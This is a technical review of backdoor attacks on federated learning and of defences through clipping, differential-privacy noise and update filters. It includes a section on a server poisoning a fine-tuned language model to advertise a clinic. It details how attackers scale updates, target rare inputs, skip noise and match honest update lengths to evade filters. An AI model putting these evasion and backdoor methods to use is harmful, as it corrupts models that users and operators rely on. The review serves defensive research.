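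In the defense tests, one attacker took part in every round. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clipping bound and would keep the enlarged update just within it. They tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the tightest bound left nearly all of them unchanged.

A bound of 3 stopped the attack without any noise and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary digits. A bound of 5 did not stop it. Sun and colleagues then kept the bound at 5 and added noise of 0.025 to each parameter, which weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. Noise can therefore partly make up for a bound that is too loose, but in this experiment the right bound made it unnecessary. Sun and colleagues offer no method for choosing the bound or the noise level, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which bound will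 stop it.

### Signal and noise in one round

In the paper's text, 0.025 is the variance of the noise, but in the figure's label it is σ, the standard deviation. The paper is also unclear about whether the server added the noise to the average or to the sum before dividing by 30. Both choices greatly affect how much noise ends up in the average. At a bound of 5, the attacker can move the average by at most 5/30, or 0.167, and the table compares that with the noise in a single direction.

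| Meaning of 0.025 | Noise added to | σ in the average | Largest pull ÷ noise, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Average | 0.025 | 6.7 |
| Variance | Average | 0.158 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | Sum | 0.0008 | 200 |
| Variance | Sum | 0.005 | 32 |

The calculations here use the first reading, a standard deviation of 0.025 in the average. This reading matches the figure and the method of McMahan and colleagues. It also fits the name "weak", since the second reading would give a noise multiplier of about 0.95, close to the values used for real privacy guarantees.

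Noise in the attacker's direction can't explain why the backdoor got weaker on any of the four readings, because the attacker's largest pull in one round is at least as strong as that noise. With an attacker in every round, the ratio of pull to noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a ratio of 6.7 after one round becomes 67 after 100.

The total amount of noise may be the better explanation. The server adds noise to every parameter, so in a network with a million parameters, a standard deviation of 0.025 produces a noise vector of length 25, 150 times as long as the attacker's contribution. This noise disturbs everything the model has learned, and the clients have to repair the damage in the next round. Twenty-nine honest clients help restore the model's ability to read digits, but only the attacker, whose update is clipped, helps restore the backdoor. The honest clients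 may also have images of sevens that counteract the backdoor.

However, a noise vector of length 25 should have ruined the model too, because most honest updates were shorter than 2. Since accuracy barely fell, the server may have added the noise to the sum after all. The total length of the noise would then be about 0.8. Honest training could more plausibly succeed with that much noise, which is still five times the attacker's largest contribution.

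### What is left of the privacy guarantee

The noise multiplier here is 0.025 / 0.167 = 0.15. For a client who takes part in a single round, that gives an ε of about 50 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a worst-case observer of the averaged update could be almost certain whether that client took part. Choosing clients at random lowers ε somewhat, and each additional round raises it. If the noise was added to the sum rather than the average, the multiplier is only 0.005 and the guarantee is far weaker.

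The group-privacy bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for weak DP, even against one malicious client. Only experiments support the defense, and they cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. Sun and colleagues noted that their attacker might do better by designing the most damaging update within the norm bound, or by planning across several rounds.

### Fifty clients out of a thousand

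Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping and noise on a larger federated task, predicting the next word in Reddit posts. The server picked 1,000 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to end certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious". The attacker knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled the malicious updates to stay within it.

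The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round (50 of 1,000), but how well it worked depended on the sentence. At a clipping bound of 15, five of the ten test sentences needed updates that exceeded the bound. The other five stayed within it, and with noise of 0.1 the attack still reached 25% backdoor accuracy. For comparison, the model's ordinary predictions are right only about 20% of the time.

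The same arithmetic helps explain this result. One client can move the average by at most 15/1,000, or 0.015, and noise of 0.1 is nearly seven times as large. That is strong protection for one client in one round. But fifty clients pushing in the same direction can move the average by 0.75, which is 7.5 times the noise. The noise therefore fails to hide the group's combined effect, just as the noise in DP-SGD fails to hide a trigger shared by many records.

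Clipping contributed more to the defense than noise in this experiment too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attack makes the malicious update longer, and clipping directly limits that length. But bounds tight enough and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy. This result is much less favorable than the one on handwriting. The tasks are very different, and half of the backdoors here did not need updates longer than the server allowed.

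Some backdoors require shorter updates than others. Replacing "delicious" with the far more common word "amazing" cut the required update length from 53.3 to 37.3. An unusual opening also helps the attacker, because honest clients rarely train on anything like it. In the image experiments, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than one for green cars, probably because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars and training on them overwrote the backdoor.

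### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely have

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built their reply to Sun and colleagues, *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, on this weakness. They used sevens from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, instead of sevens in ordinary handwriting, and labeled them as ones. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are absent from the dataset, and labeled them "truck". For a classifier that sorts tweets into positive and negative, they used friendly tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos.

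The inputs are natural and an ordinary model would usually get them right, but few clients have any in their data. That helps the attacker because training by honest clients does little to correct the backdoor, and because the backdoor may need only a small change to the model.

Wang and colleagues support the second point with a theorem. Suppose that altering each of k rare inputs by a length of at most r is enough to make the model give the attacker's answer. Then an attacker can plant a backdoor on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights of one layer by at most

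r · √k / ρ,

where ρ is larger when the layer responds to different inputs in more distinct ways. The model's answers on the other inputs in the proof stay exactly the same. A matching lower bound shows that the change can't be small if a rare input closely resembles an ordinary one that needs a different answer. Both results assume that the layer's responses to all of these inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Few real models meet that condition on a full training set, so the theorem explains why rare inputs suit an attacker better than it predicts the size of a real update.

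Wang and colleagues tested the first point directly by giving honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels. When about 2% of honest clients held half of these inputs, the attack got weaker but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when about 5% of honest clients held 90% of the inputs.

Clipping alone did not stop these backdoors. *Attack of the Tails* used a limit of 2 for both CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, tighter than the bound of 3 that had protected EMNIST a year earlier. One attacker took part in every tenth round and kept the malicious model close to the shared one, so its updates stayed within the limit. Even an attacker who trained on poisoned data without limiting the length of its updates gradually implanted the backdoor. In a separate test without defenses, attacking only once every 100 rounds slowed the backdoor's progress but didn't prevent it.

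The comparison with Sun and colleagues isn't exact, because training started from models that were already 88% accurate on EMNIST and 77.68% accurate on CIFAR-10. But this is realistic, since many federated systems keep updating a working model.

### What weak DP did to rare airplanes

Wang and colleagues tested weak DP on CIFAR-10 with noise levels from about 0.0005 to 0.003 and found that noise could defend against the Southwest backdoor. This differs from their paper's introduction, which describes the attacks as robust to defenses based on differential privacy. They objected that more noise lowered accuracy on the whole test set, on ordinary airplanes, and most of all on correctly labeled Southwest planes.

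The setup also favored the defender somewhat. Ten honest clients had correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, so the attacker wasn't the only one training on these inputs. A backdoor that no honest client's data could correct might have survived more noise.

The network had about 9.2 million parameters, so noise of 0.002 on each one has a total length of about 6 in every round. That is three times the longest update that the server would accept from any client. Ten clients took part in each round, so with a limit of 2 the attacker could move the average by 0.2, which is 100 times the noise level on a single parameter but much less than the total noise.

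Again, the noise probably works by disturbing the whole model, which would explain its effect on rare airplanes. Many clients restore what the model has learned about common images in every round, but only a few can do so for Southwest planes. The backdoor and the correct answer both depend on those few clients, so the noise weakens both.

A low attack success rate (ASR) on a rare input therefore doesn't show that the model classifies it correctly. The model may have stopped calling the plane a truck without learning to call it an airplane. Overall accuracy would barely reflect the problem because such inputs are rare. A defender would have to test them separately, with correct labels, and may not know which inputs to try if the server has no client data.

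### Newer attacks with a single client

More recent attacks need fewer malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues tested clipping without noise on CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 20 clients. The attacker knows the defense and sees the honest updates before sending its own, but against clipping it only has to scale its update to the maximum length allowed. Clipping reduced the backdoor's ASR only from 99.62% to 90.49%, with a clean accuracy of 87.93%. The researchers report that any bound small enough to stop this one client would reduce accuracy so much that the model would be unusable.

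No bound worked as well here as the bound of 3 did on EMNIST. This could be because one client in 20 has more influence over each average than one in 30, or because CIFAR-10 is a harder task than reading digits.

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested weak DP against three attacks. They simulated 100 clients, with 10 in each round, and ran each attack for 50 rounds, so a single malicious client took part only about five times. The server clipped updates at 1.0 and added noise with σ = 0.0015. Neurotoxin, the oldest of the attacks, hides the backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes. A3FL adjusts the trigger to the current shared model. DOPA adjusts it to several simulated models at once, so that the trigger works however the honest clients train.

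| Attack | Malicious clients | ASR, no defense | ASR, clipping at 1.0 | ASR, clipping at 0.1 | ASR, clipping at 1.0 plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% | 1.67% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% | 97.46% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.36% | 100% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% | 100% |

Clipping accounted for almost all of the reduction in Neurotoxin's success, and noise lowered it by less than two more points. Against the newer attacks, the same noise made almost no difference. Tighter clipping helped more, cutting the success of a single A3FL client to about a quarter, but DOPA still succeeded 90.64% of the time.

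The DOPA result on CIFAR-10 is partly misleading as a measure of planted backdoors, because the optimized trigger exploits weaknesses that the model already has. When Qin and colleagues tested the trigger on a clean model that had never received a malicious update, it succeeded 50.38% of the time. No amount of noise in the updates could be expected to push the ASR much below that rate.

TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, gives clearer evidence. There the trigger did not show the same effect on models that had excluded the malicious updates, so the backdoor had to come mostly from training. DOPA's ASR was 91.31% under weak DP and 77.98% without any defense, so there was no sign that the noise protected the model. All of these figures come from runs with one fixed random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

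A trigger that fits the model's existing weaknesses should need only a small change in the weights, and rare inputs give the attacker a similar advantage. Clipping updates at 1.0 still lets the attacker move the average by 0.1 in each round it joins, which is 67 times the noise in that direction. An attacker who needs only a small update can use all of that influence for the backdoor.

### Large language models and a dishonest server

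Noise is harder to add to large models, which have many more parameters. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) added noise while four clients trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each client clipped its update at 5 and added its own noise before sending it. The noise multiplier was 0.0001, the largest value at which training remained stable. At 0.0005 the model learned poorly.

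Even the stable setting made the model's answers much worse. Another language model graded them from 0 to 10, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 3.69 without any attack. With LoRA, it fell from 7.46 to 3.85. Zhu and colleagues did not test clipping on its own, so it may account for some of the loss, but the noise was also substantial. A multiplier of 0.0001 means a standard deviation of 0.0005 per parameter. Over eight billion parameters, this gives the noise a total length of about 45, nine times that of the longest permitted update.

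This noise gave the clients no meaningful privacy. For one client in one round, a noise multiplier of 0.0001 gives an ε of roughly 50 million. Zhu and colleagues call the setting a light perturbation and not a practical DP defense.

The backdoor, which made the model recommend a particular clinic when a question contained the trigger phrase, survived with an ASR of 100% under full training and 95% with LoRA. However, the attacker was the server, so this result doesn't measure how well weak DP works against malicious clients. The server used the clients' updates to work out roughly what their training data looked like, had another language model write similar questions and answers that included an advertisement for the clinic, and trained the finished model on them just before release. The clients' noise was added before this poisoned training, and nothing clipped or noised the poisoned training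 itself.

Noise could interfere only with the first part of the attack, the recovery of words from the updates. It made the recovery less reliable and the poisoned answers more generic. But the server hardly needed the recovered words to plant the backdoor. In a separate test without noise, a server that used only invented medical questions reached an ASR of 93%. However, the quality score on ordinary questions dropped from 7.69 to 4.67, and users might notice the drop.

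The clients' noise almost removes that warning sign, because it makes the honest model nearly as bad as the backdoored one. On ordinary questions, the honest model scored only 3.69 and the backdoored one 3.28, so users comparing the two would see little difference.

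## Central and local privacy budgets in federated learning

To give a useful privacy guarantee, a federated system has to add more noise than weak DP does. Either the server (central DP) or the clients (local DP) can add it. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes the two by their assumptions about trust and control over raw data. For a backdoor defense, the choice also determines whether an attacker can avoid the noise.

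### Trust, protection and equal values of ε

Under central DP, clients have to trust the server with their noiseless updates, and trust it to clip them and add noise correctly. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) argues that this requires much less trust than handing over the data. Under local DP, the server sees only noisy updates, so clients don't need to trust it, but it has to trust them to add the noise.

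The two methods also protect different things. Central DP protects a whole client by hiding its participation from anyone who sees the shared model. Strictly defined, local DP requires a client's messages to have nearly the same distribution for any two possible inputs. Naseri and colleagues instead run DP-SGD on each client, which protects individual records.

The same ε can therefore give different levels of protection. A record-level guarantee becomes much weaker when group privacy extends it to a whole client. A client-level guarantee, however, covers each of the client's records at the same ε, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. On MNIST with ε of about 0.4, they could certify predictions against about five malicious clients under client-level DP, however many bad images those clients held.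 Under record-level DP, they could certify against only about 12 poisoned images, although the two tests also used different numbers of clients.

Because central and local budgets are not comparable, Naseri and colleagues measured privacy by how often an attacker could correctly guess whether a particular record was in the training data. Four clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100. Without a defense, a malicious client guessed correctly 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Local DP at ε = 8.6 lowered this to 55%, central DP at ε = 5.8 to 52%, and weak DP only to 71%. A malicious server guessed correctly 91% of the time, and local DP lowered that to 53%. Central DP offers no protection against a malicious server because it relies on the server being honest. Local and central DP each lowered the classifier's accuracy from 82% to just under 70%.

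### One attacker in every round

For their main backdoor test, Naseri and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiment with 2,400 clients, each holding 100 digits from EMNIST. The server picked 24 clients per round for 300 rounds, and one of them was always an attacker. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labeled them all "0". On CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and the attacker labeled red cars as cats. In both experiments, the attacker scaled up its updates so that averaging would not dilute them.

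| Defense | EMNIST setting | ASR | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 setting | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 92% | – | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping only | C = 3 | 7% | about 90% | – | – | – |
| Clipping only | C = 5 | 37% | about 90% | C = 10 | 26% | no loss |
| Weak DP | C = 5, σ = 0.025 | 16% | about 90% | C = 10, σ = 0.012 | 14% | not stated |
| Local DP | ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% | ε = 2.5 | 10% | 67% |
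| Local DP | ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% | ε = 7 | 43% | 79% |
| Central DP | ε = 3 | 6% | 78% | ε = 2.8 | 8% | 78% |
| Central DP | ε = 8 | 38% | 83% | ε = 6 | 48% | 82% |

Naseri and colleagues found that central DP had lower attack success rates and higher accuracy than local DP at the stricter privacy budgets. They give the accuracy of local DP on EMNIST at ε = 3 as both 62% and 69% without explaining the difference, but the comparison holds with either figure. They conclude that both kinds of DP defend better than clipping or weak DP.

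The paper's results for central DP on EMNIST don't support that conclusion. Its summary compares an ASR of 6% for central DP at ε = 3 with 37% for clipping alone, but the first used a clipping bound of 3 and the second a bound of 5. Clipping at 3 without noise had an ASR of 7%, so the noise lowered the ASR by one percentage point and accuracy by about 12 points. Noise also made little difference to the ASR at the looser budget of ε = 8, where central DP used a bound of 5 and had an ASR of 38%, compared with 37% for that bound alone. The change in the clipping bound therefore explains almost all of the rise in central DP's ASR from 6% to 38%, which could be mistaken for an effect of weaker privacy.

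The weak DP result is hard to reconcile with this. Weak DP used the same bound of 5 with noise of 0.025 and had an ASR of 16%. Central DP at ε = 8 used a noise multiplier of 1. With 24 clients, that should put noise of about 0.21 in the average, roughly eight times as much, and more noise should not have let the ASR return to 38%. The two implementations may have scaled the noise differently. The published formula for central DP divides by the sampling probability instead of the number of sampled clients. The experiments can't have used that formula as written, because it gives noise of 500 per parameter, which would destroy any model.

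Noise did seem to weaken the backdoor elsewhere, though it also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping at 10 left an ASR of 26%. Central DP at ε = 2.8 used the same bound and lowered the ASR to 8%, but accuracy also fell to 78%. The local DP results are the clearest evidence, because both budgets used the same clipping bound on each dataset. Tightening the budget cut the ASR from 47% to 10% on EMNIST and from 43% to 10% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by 13 or 20 points on EMNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

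### How far to trust the budgets

The privacy budgets in this study are also hard to reproduce from the published settings. For local DP at ε = 7 on CIFAR-10, the clipping bound was 10 and the noise 0.01. In a batch of 20 images, one record can shift the average gradient by 10/20 = 0.5, which is 50 times the noise in a single step. Standard accounting would put ε in the thousands rather than at 7. For central DP on EMNIST, the reported ε of 3 is instead higher than the settings imply. A noise multiplier of 2.5 with 1% of clients in each of 300 rounds should give an ε below 1. The ε values in the table are therefore safer to read as labels for settings than as measured strengths of privacy.

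Even a correct budget would not cover this attack. The accounting for central DP assumes that the server picks clients at random, so a typical client takes part in about three of the 300 rounds, but the attacker took part in all of them. Random selection would produce an average of one attacker per round only if about 4% of the clients were malicious, or roughly 100 of the 2,400. For a group of that size, ε = 3 allows the probability of any outcome to change by a factor of up to e³⁰⁰. This bound is too weak to guarantee a low ASR, so the low ASR is only an experimental result.

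### The cost in accuracy

On EMNIST, central DP at ε = 3 lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, and local DP lowered it to below 70%. Naseri and colleagues describe DP as "only slightly decreasing utility", but few people would call these losses slight for a task as easy as reading digits.

Accuracy fell further on tweets. The researchers treated each of 660,120 Twitter accounts as a client and trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative. The attacker inserted "I feel great" into tweets and labeled them negative. Without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 95% and accuracy was about 80%. Clipping at 15 lowered the ASR to 43% without reducing accuracy. Local DP at ε = 1.9 lowered the ASR to 20% and accuracy to 58%, and central DP at ε = 2.2 lowered them to 15% and 55%.

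With two classes of similar size, guessing would be right about half the time, so a model with 55% accuracy has learned almost nothing. Its low ASR is therefore not good evidence of a defense. Clipping alone is arguably the better result here, with an ASR of 43% and a working classifier.

The claim of a small loss fits the Reddit experiment somewhat better. In that experiment, 51,548 users trained a next-word predictor, with about ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the predictor to complete three sentences about London with chosen words, such as "living in London is cheap". The ranges below cover the three sentences.

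| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78–83% | about 20% |
| Clipping, C = 10 | 60–70% | about 20% |
| Weak DP | 55–60% | 17% |
| Local DP, ε = 1.7 | 43–55% | 15% |
| Central DP, ε = 1.2 | 39–50% | 16% |

Naseri and colleagues call the accuracy loss here very small and point to the large number of participants. The loss is about four points, but the model started at only 20%, so it lost about a fifth of its correct predictions. Noise contributed to the defense, since the attack success rate was about 20 points lower with central DP than with clipping alone at the same bound. But the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time, even with a stricter privacy budget than any in the image experiments.

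Central DP works poorly for small groups because the server divides the noise among fewer updates. In a separate privacy test, ten clients trained a model to classify faces by gender. Central DP cut accuracy from 89% to 57% at ε = 4.7 and to 83% at ε = 8.1, but a budget as loose as 8.1 gives little protection to a whole client. Groups of hospitals may have only a dozen members, so if they mainly want to stop backdoors, they would do better to tune the clipping bound first and add noise only if they also need privacy.

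### More attackers

Naseri and colleagues then increased the number of attackers. For both image datasets, they used 100 clients in every round, and the following results are for ten attackers. On EMNIST, central DP cut the ASR from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, central DP cut the ASR from about 58% to about 30%, and local DP cut it to about 36%, with accuracy just under 80% for both.

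With 30 attackers on EMNIST, local DP lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 35%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 70%. No method made the model safe once half the clients were malicious. With 50 attackers on EMNIST, clipping at 5 cut the ASR from 98% to 47% and kept accuracy at 91%. Weak DP lowered the ASR only five points further, to 42%, and reduced accuracy by another seven points. On CIFAR-10 with 50 attackers, the ASR was 68% with clipping and 60% with weak DP.

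Accuracy was a poor warning sign of an attack in these tests. With 90 attackers among 100 clients and no defense, the EMNIST model still classified about 88% of ordinary digits correctly.

### Attackers who skip the noise

All the local DP results so far assume that attackers run DP-SGD like everyone else. This assumption is plausible if an attacker can poison the data on a phone but cannot alter the training software. An attacker with full control of the device can turn the noise off.

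Naseri and colleagues tested local DP applied only to the honest clients. The attack success rate rose above its level with no defense, so the noise helped the attackers. Accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST with 30 attackers and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that DP limits the solutions a client can reach when it trains on its own data. A client that skips DP has more freedom and can influence the shared model more. For example, suppose 70 honest clients and 30 attackers contribute equally, so the attackers supply 30% of what the model learns in a round. If clipping and noise halve the useful part of each honest update, the attackers' share rises to 30/(35 + 30), or 46%, even though their updates are unchanged. The honest clients' noise does little to hide the backdoor because it partly cancels in the average, while the attackers' updates add up,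 as the gradients of a shared trigger do in DP-SGD.

In the study's local DP algorithm, the server doesn't clip updates, so an attacker's update can be any length. The server could add its own bound, but noise on every parameter can make honest updates very long, and a bound loose enough to accept them would also allow long malicious updates. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li and colleagues also compare attackers who apply local noise with those who skip it, but against servers that filter updates.

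Central DP does not have this weakness, since the server clips every update and adds the noise itself. If clients trust the server, central DP is the better choice against backdoors. If they don't, local DP protects their records from the server, but it can't be relied on to stop an attacker who controls a device.

### Certificates against malicious clients

Central DP also allows proofs that cover any attack by a limited number of clients. Xie and colleagues extended the bound of Ma and colleagues from poisoned records to malicious clients, and added a second guarantee, called certified prediction. It concerns the model's expected confidence in each class, averaged over the randomness of private training. Let F_A be that confidence for the top class on some input and F_B the confidence for the runner-up, both for models trained without attackers. One malicious client can't change the predicted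 class if

F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

The exponent is 2ε because, leaving δ aside, one client can lower the top class's confidence by a factor of e^ε and raise the runner-up's by the same factor. The top class would need about 403 times the runner-up's confidence at ε = 3, but only about 3.5 times at ε = 0.63.

For more clients, the prediction is safe against any k smaller than

K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

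A smaller ε raises K if the confidences stay the same, but it also requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence and brings F_A and F_B closer together. The best ε is therefore somewhere in the middle, and Xie and colleagues searched for it on two-class tasks with 200 clients.

The best budget for telling zeros from ones on MNIST was ε = 0.63. At that budget, some predictions were certified against about four malicious clients, or 2% of the total, and clean accuracy was 97.42%, compared with 99.66% without DP. Four is close to the limit for this setup. The experiment used δ = 0.0029 because there were only 200 clients, and with that δ the formula gives K = 4.5 even if the model is completely certain of every answer.

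Telling airplanes from birds on CIFAR-10 was harder. At ε = 0.145, the budget that certified robustness against the largest number of malicious clients, a single model averaged 64.36% accuracy, compared with 81.90% without DP and 50% for random guessing. Training lasted only three rounds on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, where the model had been pretrained on CIFAR-100. More rounds would use more of the budget.

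The number of certified clients is a maximum over all test images, and most images have weaker certificates. Xie and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate against k malicious clients. For CIFAR-10, they averaged the predictions of 100 separately trained models:

| ε per model | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
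|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% |

The best setting certified just under half of the images against two malicious clients out of 200, and almost none against five. The averaged models did far better in actual attacks, with accuracy above 82% even against ten malicious clients. The server could have achieved similar robustness without noise by taking the median of the client updates for each parameter. This gave 87.56% accuracy under the backdoor attack with ten attackers, slightly more than any of the private settings.

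Averaging the predictions of many models weakens privacy, because each model uses the clients' data again. Under simple addition, 100 models at ε = 0.32 have a combined budget of 32. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for their main certified-accuracy results. They also tested a smaller version with 70 models at ε = 0.145, for a total of about 10, which certified predictions against up to about four malicious clients on CIFAR-10 at 80% confidence. A defender who deploys only one model spends only that model's budget, but the certificate applies to the average prediction, so that one model may still give the attacker's answer.

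The certificates hold even if attackers scale up their updates, because the server clips the updates. With ten classes instead of two, Xie and colleagues had to use larger budgets to keep reasonable accuracy, and the certificates covered fewer clients. Uneven data across clients also reduced the number of clients covered. A record-level version covers local DP, but it counts poisoned records instead of clients and assumes malicious clients follow the training protocol. Xie and colleagues did not study the case where only honest clients add noise, leaving it for future work.

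## Combining noise with filters for malicious clients

Under local DP, attackers who turn off the noise can gain more influence over the shared model than they would have with no defense. But their updates then lack the noise that every honest update contains, and a server that sees individual updates could check for this difference. Update filters check the updates in each round and discard any that look malicious before the server averages the rest. Noise and filters seem to complement each other, because noise weakens attackers who add it and a filter might catch those who skip it, but noise also hides the differences that most filters rely on.

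### How update filters work

Filters assume that malicious updates are a minority and differ measurably from honest ones. Krum, an older filter, measures the straight-line distance between every pair of updates and discards those with the greatest total distance from the rest. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the angle between each pair, groups updates that point in similar directions and discards the outliers. An attacker can shorten a malicious update to an ordinary length, but this doesn't change its direction.

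Other filters use more than one distance or angle. MESAS combines six statistical measures. FreqFed converts each update into frequencies and clusters the main components. DeepSight uses auxiliary data to measure how much the predictions of each client's model differ from those of the shared model. FLShield has other clients test the candidate models on their own data and vote on whether each one looks malicious.

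Li and colleagues tested all six filters in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. They point out that a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't prove that a filter can recognize attackers, because it may be discarding most of the updates it receives. They therefore also report the retention rate, the share of updates that survive the filter, separately for malicious and honest clients. A good filter keeps few malicious updates and most honest ones.

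They found that without noise, malicious updates point in nearly the same direction as each other. Honest updates are moderately similar to each other and less similar to malicious ones. When every client adds DP noise, the angles between updates are close to 90 degrees for all three kinds of pair, and the distances are uniformly large and overlap.

### What noise does to angles and distances

A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose clients i and j each take one DP-SGD step on a batch of b samples, in a model with d parameters. Each client's update is its average clipped gradient plus noise:

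uᵢ = gᵢ + nᵢ,

where the noise has a standard deviation of zC/b in each coordinate. The usual measure of direction is the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is

uᵢ · uⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ + gᵢ · nⱼ + nᵢ · gⱼ + nᵢ · nⱼ.

The last three terms average out to zero because the two clients draw their noise independently. The noise therefore leaves the expected dot product unchanged, but it makes both updates much longer:

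‖uᵢ‖² ≈ ‖gᵢ‖² + d · (zC/b)².

If both average gradients have length C, dividing gives

cosine of the noisy updates ≈ original cosine / (1 + z²d/b²).

With d = 1,000,000, b = 64 and z = 1, the term z²d/b² is about 244. The noise reduces the cosine between two malicious updates from 0.9 to about 0.0037, and between two honest updates from 0.5 to about 0.0020. The cosine between two vectors of pure noise with a million entries varies by about 0.001 around zero. The gap between the malicious and honest pairs is only 1.6 times that variation, so a filter that checks one pair at a time will often confuse them.

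Distances behave differently if the attackers skip the noise. The table below uses the same settings, with plausible cosines for each kind of pair.

| Pair of clients | Original cosine | Distance, no noise | Distance, only honest clients add noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 0.5 | 1.0C | 22.1C |
| One honest, one malicious | 0.2 | 1.3C | 15.7C |
| Two malicious | 0.9 | 0.4C | 0.4C |

Once noise is added, honest updates are farther from each other than from the malicious ones. A filter like Krum, which selects the updates closest to the others, will therefore select malicious updates.

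These figures assume an average gradient of length C, which requires every sample's gradient to reach the clipping bound and point the same way. Real average gradients are shorter, so the noise hides more. At a fifth of that length, the 244 becomes about 6,100. But clients usually take several steps before sending an update. A steady gradient grows faster than the noise over those steps, as a shared trigger does in central DP-SGD, so T steps divide the 244 by T. A filter can also pool many pairs to detect a difference too small to see in one.

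### Attackers who adapt to the noise

Qi, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested whether local noise stops backdoors without a filter. They divided three image datasets, including the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, among 100 clients, 15% of them malicious, and trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset. Each client clipped its whole update and added Gaussian noise before sending it. The privacy guarantee is in a different form, Rényi DP with order 1.2 and ε = 5, so the budget isn't comparable with the others here.

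| Training and attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ASR | FEMNIST accuracy | FEMNIST ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, existing attack | 98.9% | 99.8% | 84.5% | 100% | 68.4% | 96.4% |
| Local DP, attackers add noise | 97.8% | 14.5% | 78.1% | 3.1% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| Local DP, attackers skip noise | 97.9% | 17.1% | 78.3% | 2.4% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Local DP, adapted attack | 91.5% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

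On MNIST, local DP cut the ASR from 99.8% to 14.5% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Skipping the noise barely helped the attackers on the two handwriting datasets. The honest clients, 85% of the total, still added theirs, so the noise in the average was about 92% as strong as if every client had added it.

The adapted attack also leaves out the noise, but it enlarges the malicious updates to match the length of the honest, noisy ones. In this setup, a noisy update was about 100 times as long as the gradient inside it. The server therefore couldn't reject the malicious updates for their length without rejecting the honest ones too. If 15% of clients send updates 100 times the usual gradient length, their combined pull can be 15 units, against at most 0.85 from the honest clients' gradients. The ASR on MNIST returned to 99.8%.

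The attack is easier to notice than that figure suggests. Accuracy fell by 6 points on MNIST and 28 on FEMNIST, and a server that tests its model would probably investigate the larger drop. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was exactly 10%, which means the model gave every image the same label, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. The 100% ASR there is evidence that the attack broke the model, but not that it planted a working backdoor.

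They then tried to stop the attack with existing filters and robust averages, and with a filter of their own called Robust-DPFL. For each update u, the server computes a detection score,

Z(u) = |(1/d) · Σₖ u[k]|,

which is the average of the update's entries, ignoring the sign of the result. Noise entries are independent, so positive and negative ones nearly cancel. For ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, the average of the noise varies about 3,300 times less than a single entry does. The entries of a gradient are correlated and tend to leave a small nonzero average, which the attackers have multiplied by about 100. In each round, the server sorts the scores into two groups with a standard clustering method, k-means, and discards every update in the group with the higher average.

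| Server's method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ASR | FEMNIST accuracy | FEMNIST ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.51% | 99.84% | 50.01% | 98.22% | 10.01% | 99.97% |
| Median of each parameter | 79.48% | 18.44% | 29.06% | 61.64% | 10.00% | 100% |
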